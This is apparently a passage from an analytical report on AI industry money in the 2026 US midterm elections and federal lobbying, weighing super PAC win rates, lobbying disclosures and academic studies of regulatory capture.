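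Citation Needed puts the network's recorded receipts at $80.8 million. If it spent $37.6 million on candidates and kept just over $20 million, as Stan reports, about $23 million went elsewhere. At least $5 million of that went to Build American AI, according to NOTUS, and staff, consultants and polling probably account for much of the rest. Adding the committees' receipts together would overstate the total, because $24.5 million of Think Big's $25 million came from Leading the Future.

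The figure of just over $20 million dates from the days after the election. The proper check on it is the super PACs' next full accounts, due at the FEC on 3 December, which cover 15 October to 23 November. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the pro-Trump super PAC spent $170.7 million in the same period, more than twice what all the AI super PACs spent on candidates in the whole cycle. Its total for the year was $471.2 million.

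Broader definitions of AI money give larger sums. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits. Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, followed 17 committees in *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) and put their fundraising at more than $237 million by June. Press reports of $250 million in election spending combine AI with crypto, which accounts for about $170 million of the total.

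AI companies and their executives also gave directly to candidates' campaigns. In races that the AI super PACs stayed out of, these donations often went to people who already held power. Citation Needed's *Elections* page lists $108,887 for the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and $104,300 for the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Both hold safe seats, so the donors probably wanted goodwill and access rather than to affect the result.

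### The primaries

CNBC counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two still to face voters. The only loser was Jesse Jackson Jr., whom Think Big had spent $1.43 million supporting, more than for any other Democrat. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one, the New York primary where it supported Alex Bores.

That June contest was the most expensive of the AI campaigns. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Think Big spent $8.16 million against him. Public First's side spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on whether one uses Sledge's figures or Stan's. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

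Leading the Future defeated Bores but gained little in policy, because the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The same article reports that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, so the attacks may have helped him by making him famous. Public First's money, or the recognition a candidate ordinarily gains during a campaign, could also explain his rise. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

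White thought the donors cared less about defeating Bores than about warning other politicians. She told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, but that the winning side could use the result to send a message to other candidates. If so, voters weakened the message by choosing Lasher, who also supported the law that made Bores a target.

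The most plausible case of AI money deciding a race is the less famous March primary of Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting her. She led by little more than 1,000 votes and faced a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). With a lead that small, the spending could have decided the race, but so could anything else that helped her, including incumbency.

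### The November results

After the New York primary, the AI groups became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have been saving money, since Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028.

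| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported Republicans Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) | All three lost |
| Public First | Supported Democrats Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) | All four won |
| Public First | Supported Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) and Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Only Ricketts won |
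| Tomorrow Together | Opposed Republicans Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed Republicans Husted, Flint, Buckhout and Jay Feely, and Democrat Jimmy Gomez | All five lost |

The anti-industry groups' record of 11 wins from 11 counts Husted twice, because both groups opposed him. He lost the Ohio Senate race to Sherrod Brown even though crypto groups spent more than $64 million to help him (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

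Of the three losing candidates Leading the Future backed, only Graham was clearly a large bet on a close general election. The network spent $4.8 million on her, according to Stan, though Gage found $3.2 million in the FEC data as of 6 November. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The $509,000 for Buckhout went into her primary, which she won, according to White. Fox News described Flint's district as reliably Republican when Leading the Future chose him, and Trump had already endorsed him.

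In one Florida district, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican whom Public First supported. A voter who wanted strict AI rules and used the networks' spending as a guide would have chosen Singer, but party seems to have mattered more.

The conservative Alliance for a Better Future also lost in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, after spending roughly $2 million in total on Republican Senate candidates there. In Kansas it ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". This message is odd for a group founded to seek AI safeguards, and it somewhat supports Gage's decision to list the group among the Tech Right's allies.

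### Why win rates say so little

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so almost any group that backed Republicans in close races was going to have a poor win record. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* calculated how much of each group's general-election spending supported the winner. The share was 3% and 4% for the main Republican super PACs in Senate and House races, compared with 100% and 91% for their Democratic counterparts. Public First's results had the same partisan split, although its network wanted similar policies from both parties.

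Suppose that a Republican in a close race had a 90% chance of losing in 2026, whatever the AI groups did. The chance that all three of Leading the Future's candidates lost would then be 73%, and the chance that all nine Republicans opposed by the anti-industry groups lost would be 39%. The true chances would be higher, because a national swing affects every race at once. So AI money is not needed to explain either record. A swing to the Democrats cannot explain the loss of Gomez, the only Democrat among the ten candidates the anti-industry groups opposed, but one race is very weak evidence that AI money mattered.

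*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which super PACs reward friendly politicians and improve their own win rates by giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's 25 primary winners could reflect the same strategy, since the group often supported incumbents and candidates Trump had already endorsed.

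The anti-industry groups had the opposite incentive. They wanted to show that siding with the industry was dangerous, so they did best by attacking politicians already in trouble. Those politicians' defeats suggest good political judgement in choosing targets, but do not show that the advertisements persuaded anyone.

There is better evidence that AI mattered to voters than that AI money mattered to them. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage, and local voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The ballot measures are the stronger evidence, because people asked about a single issue in a poll often overstate its importance. If the issue did change votes, industry money could even have reduced support for the candidates it backed, at least where an opponent told voters about the money, as Andrews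 did.

### A more informative comparison

Measuring the money's effect would require comparing similar races with and without it. A researcher could compare the results of Republican candidates who had AI groups' support with those of Republicans who didn't, in districts that independent forecasters rated the same before any AI group spent money. Vote margins would be more useful than wins and losses, because a candidate who was expected to lose by eight points and lost by four may have benefited from the advertisements.

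This comparison would still be imperfect, because the AI groups have private polls and may know which candidates are about to improve. It would also need far more races than the groups entered (Leading the Future had three). If their advertisements moved the margin by one percentage point, and other differences between similar races typically moved it by four, a study would need about 250 races with AI money and 250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

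A group could learn much more by choosing at random where to advertise. It could pick a hundred similar neighbourhoods, show its online advertisements in a random half of them, and compare the votes. Campaigns sometimes run experiments like this, but a super PAC has little reason to publish the results, especially if they would disappoint its donors.

Winning elections is also only part of what these donors want. White's point about warning other politicians could be tested by comparing what legislators did before and after the attacks on Bores. For instance, legislators facing a primary may have become less willing to sponsor AI bills than colleagues who had already won theirs. So far the signs of intimidation are weak. By December the leading proposals in Congress were tougher on AI companies than those of a year earlier, though some politicians may have stayed silent without anyone noticing.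 Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Employees gave to the other side

Donations are better evidence of donors' politics than of their effect on voters. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), an analysis for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, compared executives' and employees' political donations. OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and to groups that supported him, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against him. At Anthropic, employees and executives gave to the same side.

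The donations from OpenAI employees are good evidence of conviction. Employees who own shares stand to gain if light regulation makes the company more valuable, yet they supported a candidate known for regulating it. Anthropic employees' donations are harder to interpret, because their beliefs matched their employer's political strategy. Employees of both companies also funded Dream NYC, a pro-safety group allied with Public First, according to Gage.

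The analysis does not show what most OpenAI employees think. People who make large political donations are unusual in any company, and those who disagree with their employer may have more reason to give. The employees' donations were also small compared with the executives'. Even $1 million would have been 4% of the $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave to Leading the Future.

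## What do lobbying records and studies show about who shapes AI policy?

Meta, Google and Microsoft spend far more on federal lobbying than OpenAI or Anthropic, though the two labs are increasing their budgets faster. Researchers have found officials repeating the industry's arguments. Neither finding shows that a company's influence changed a decision in its favor, and nobody has yet measured that effect for federal AI policy as a whole.

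People who write about corporate power often run four different claims together.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spending: a company paid for lobbying | Disclosure reports | Whether officials listened |
| Access: officials heard its case | Meeting records, witness lists, accounts from people present | Whether they agreed |
| Adoption: officials used its wording or proposal | Dated texts showing that the company used it first and others did not | Whether they already held the view |
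| Influence: the company changed the outcome | A good estimate of what officials would have done otherwise | Whether the change harmed the public |

Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Despite this spending and access, the Commerce Department issued an order in June that took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

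### What the companies spend

Companies with their own lobbyists report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. In the table, the 2025 figures for the four largest spenders come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. Most of the 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta's figure for its latest quarter comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

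| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million (first quarter); $5.9 million (third quarter) |
| Google | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million (first half) |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | About $5 million (first half) |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million (second quarter) |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million (first quarter); $1.97 million (second quarter) |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $1 million (first quarter); $1.2 million (second quarter) |

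No company spent more on lobbying than Meta in 2025. But Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and copyright, so their totals cover more than AI, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The newcomers' spending is growing faster. OpenAI's nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic's nearly tripled, while Google's and Microsoft's hardly changed. Nvidia's had already grown sevenfold in 2025.

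Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That is about 2.4% of the $5.33 billion that LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* records for all federal lobbying that year. The true share is probably lower, because lobbyists don't have to divide their fees by subject, and a filing that mentions AI may cover a lot of other work.

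Some published totals are too high for a different reason. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own totals add up to only $4.4 million. Double counting is the most likely explanation, because a company's total is meant to include what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money again as fees. If POGO's third-quarter figure is inflated to the same degree, the companies spent about $5.4 million that quarter, which is still more than in the second.

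Lobbying reports omit most of the political money from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. The founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future, nearly twice what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025.

The sums are also small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would take about 15 minutes to earn what it spent on lobbying in the second quarter. A lab could multiply its lobbying budget several times with little effect on its finances, so its spending is a poor measure of how much it cares about a decision.

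Not all of the money opposes regulation. Anthropic outspends OpenAI and asks for binding rules, although its leaked draft bill was weaker than its public proposals. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

### Who gets a hearing

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That is more than one for every two members of Congress. Members find it hard to turn lobbyists away. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said people feel snubbed when an elected official refuses a meeting.

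Executives may get their most valuable access without a lobbyist. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying for a company generally doesn't have to register. Jensen Huang can therefore discuss chip exports with the president without registering, and the public learns of the meeting only if one of them mentions it or a reporter finds out.

Anyone can submit a written comment when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* to test a common theory called information capture, in which companies gain control of a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else. They collected comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI and removed duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and some others. They then used a language model to find the sources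 cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

Businesses cited sources less often than any other type of organisation. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while one from a university or civil society group contained nine or ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so companies may leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

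Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. They are right that the companies did not overwhelm regulators with citations. But counting citations would miss a lab's account of unpublished tests of its own model, which is information a regulator can't get elsewhere. The length filter also removed about three quarters of the original 13,698 comments, mostly from individuals, so the study is about organised commenters rather than the public.

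The study did not measure whether comments changed rules, because many of the proceedings have not led to one. The best evidence it mentions on that question is Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules on all subjects, issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they made no matching change to the binding text about two thirds of the time. They often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court. However, other research reviewed in the same paper finds that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters do.

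### When officials sound like the industry

Between 2023 and 2024, a Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted the testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. Senators tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or tackle climate change, but at the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

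That example is persuasive, but in others the senator spoke before the executive. Leach quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also quotes an executive's warning about the "Chinese model" before Senator Chris Coons's worry about China's values shaping AI, though Coons spoke four hearings earlier. Altman and an IBM executive appeared alongside Booker and Coons, so the senators may have picked up the general mood from them. They may equally have arrived with it, since both ideas were common in Washington by then.

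The paper's claim that industry witnesses dominated is also doubtful. It counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, although 21 people testified, and the ten appear to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, academics who had called for a pause in AI development. The hearings did not settle Blumenthal's position either. In 2023 he doubted a pause would happen, and by September 2026 he was pressing for a vote on his own AI bill.

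The July 2025 AI Action Plan seems a better place to look for borrowed proposals, because companies had sent the White House written requests four months earlier. OpenAI wanted relief from state AI laws and protection for training on copyrighted material. The plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds, but did not address copyright. Anthropic wanted stronger export controls and government testing of models for security risks, and the plan included versions of both. It also endorsed open-weight models, as Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had hoped.

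So companies with opposed interests could each find something they had asked for, and several had asked for the same things, such as faster construction of data centres and power plants. The White House had received more than 10,000 comments, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the outcome. Anthropic's success on export controls was also mostly limited to the written policy. In the same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China.

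### Safety as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can steer policy more subtly by using technical safety work to avoid the law or change it, a distinction the legal scholar Tim Wu made in 2003. For example, a company that trains a model on synthetic data may be able to argue that privacy law doesn't apply. Model evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities, can help prevent new laws.

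A company presents its AI evaluations as rigorous enough to support a voluntary safety policy, but when legislators propose to make testing compulsory, it replies that the science is too young for detailed rules. Governments and companies then pay for more research, which makes the voluntary system look more credible while binding rules are delayed. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, in which he called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

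This analysis relies on selected examples, so it shows that companies can use safety research in this way but not how often it works. Its best example of success comes from Europe. In 2021, Google asked lawmakers to keep open-source software out of the EU's AI Act, and the final law exempted much of it, but many independent developers wanted the same exemption.

An honest expert might have given the same advice in 2024, when the science of evaluations was young. A company's behavior once the science improves is better evidence of its motives. By June 2026 Amodei was asking for compulsory tests, which someone using the argument only to delay regulation would not have done. But the bill that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated would have required outside testing while leaving the content of the tests largely to industry, much as Yew and Judge feared.

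### What counts as capture

Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and there is evidence that industry influence produced it. This is stricter than everyday political usage, in which the term often means little more than a company getting its way. Under their definition, companies can capture regulation by weakening rules as well as by writing rules that only they can afford to follow.

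In early 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, and asked which channels of influence mattered most. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, the funding and steering of academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. They named donations and gifts as important in only 4. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

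Those answers are now partly out of date. When the interviews took place, AI super PACs had not spent anything, and one expert doubted that companies cared yet about shutting out competitors, since they had hardly begun to make money. The researchers also showed people a list of channels before asking about them, chose some interviewees for convenience, and excluded anybody working for a general-purpose AI developer. The seventeen interviews can show which channels well-placed people were watching, but not whether those channels worked.

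The experts mostly feared rules that were too weak, but Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, has the opposite worry. He draws on economic theory to argue that a few large companies gain a lot from a badly designed technology law while everyone else loses a little, so the companies work harder to shape it. He would rather leave most problems to general law on fraud, contracts and injury. His theory explains why big companies try to influence new rules, but it explains less well why OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 altogether.

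Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much broader view in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026). They searched news articles about major international AI events and identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common were attempts to frame the debate, and evasion or contested readings of existing law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The catalogue is useful for recognising tactics, but it counts them whether or not they succeeded, and journalists are more likely to report on a company exerting influence than on one whose requests were ignored.

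### OpenAI's subpoenas

Lobbying reports omit some kinds of pressure, such as the subpoenas OpenAI sent in 2025 to several nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit from Elon Musk, who wanted to stop its conversion into a more conventional company. That October, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home at dinner time. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, the California AI safety bill, which Encode was promoting and legislators were still debating when the subpoena arrived.

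OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's position. The company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk. Calvin said Musk had nothing to do with Encode.

Kwon's explanation is partly reasonable, because a company sued by a competitor may fairly ask whether that competitor is paying for outside support. That could justify questions about Musk's money, but not a demand for messages about a state bill. The explanation is less convincing for the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that received a similar demand though it had not joined the lawsuit. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the demands did not seem great.

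The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and Encode went on criticising AI companies. They may still have discouraged other groups from speaking out. A small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and if it keeps quiet to avoid one, researchers have no record of that decision.

### What companies could not get

The AI industry's money and access were not enough to win a federal override of state AI laws in 2025. The proposal failed twice in Congress. The second time, when its supporters tried to pass it through the annual defence bill, Senator Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block the whole bill over it, according to NYU Stern's *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*.

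Security officials changed the administration's mind about AI safety after safety campaigners had failed to. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the government's AI Safety Institute and declared that its standards would no longer limit innovators. Within a year the same body was preparing to review frontier models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts, and the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Anthropic still had some influence on this change, because it built the model and first described what it could do. But it could not control what followed, including the order to suspend its own products.

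Lobbying has less influence on courts than on Congress. Anthropic won one of its cases against the government and lost the other, and its lobbying budget did not help in either. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* says the dispute intensified the debate over legal limits on the government's use of AI.

Voters are a weaker check on most of these decisions because few of them follow export licences or testing rules. They matter more when the decision is about something they can see from their homes. In November 2026, local voters rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure, despite the industry's lobbying and advertising.

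These defeats show that companies don't control AI policy, but companies may still have a great deal of influence over decisions that fewer people watch. The best-documented case is the shortening of the White House's model reviews after David Sacks and industry leaders objected. The original 90-day draft records what the government was about to do before they objected, and most claims of influence lack such a record. Even so, Trump may not have needed much persuading.
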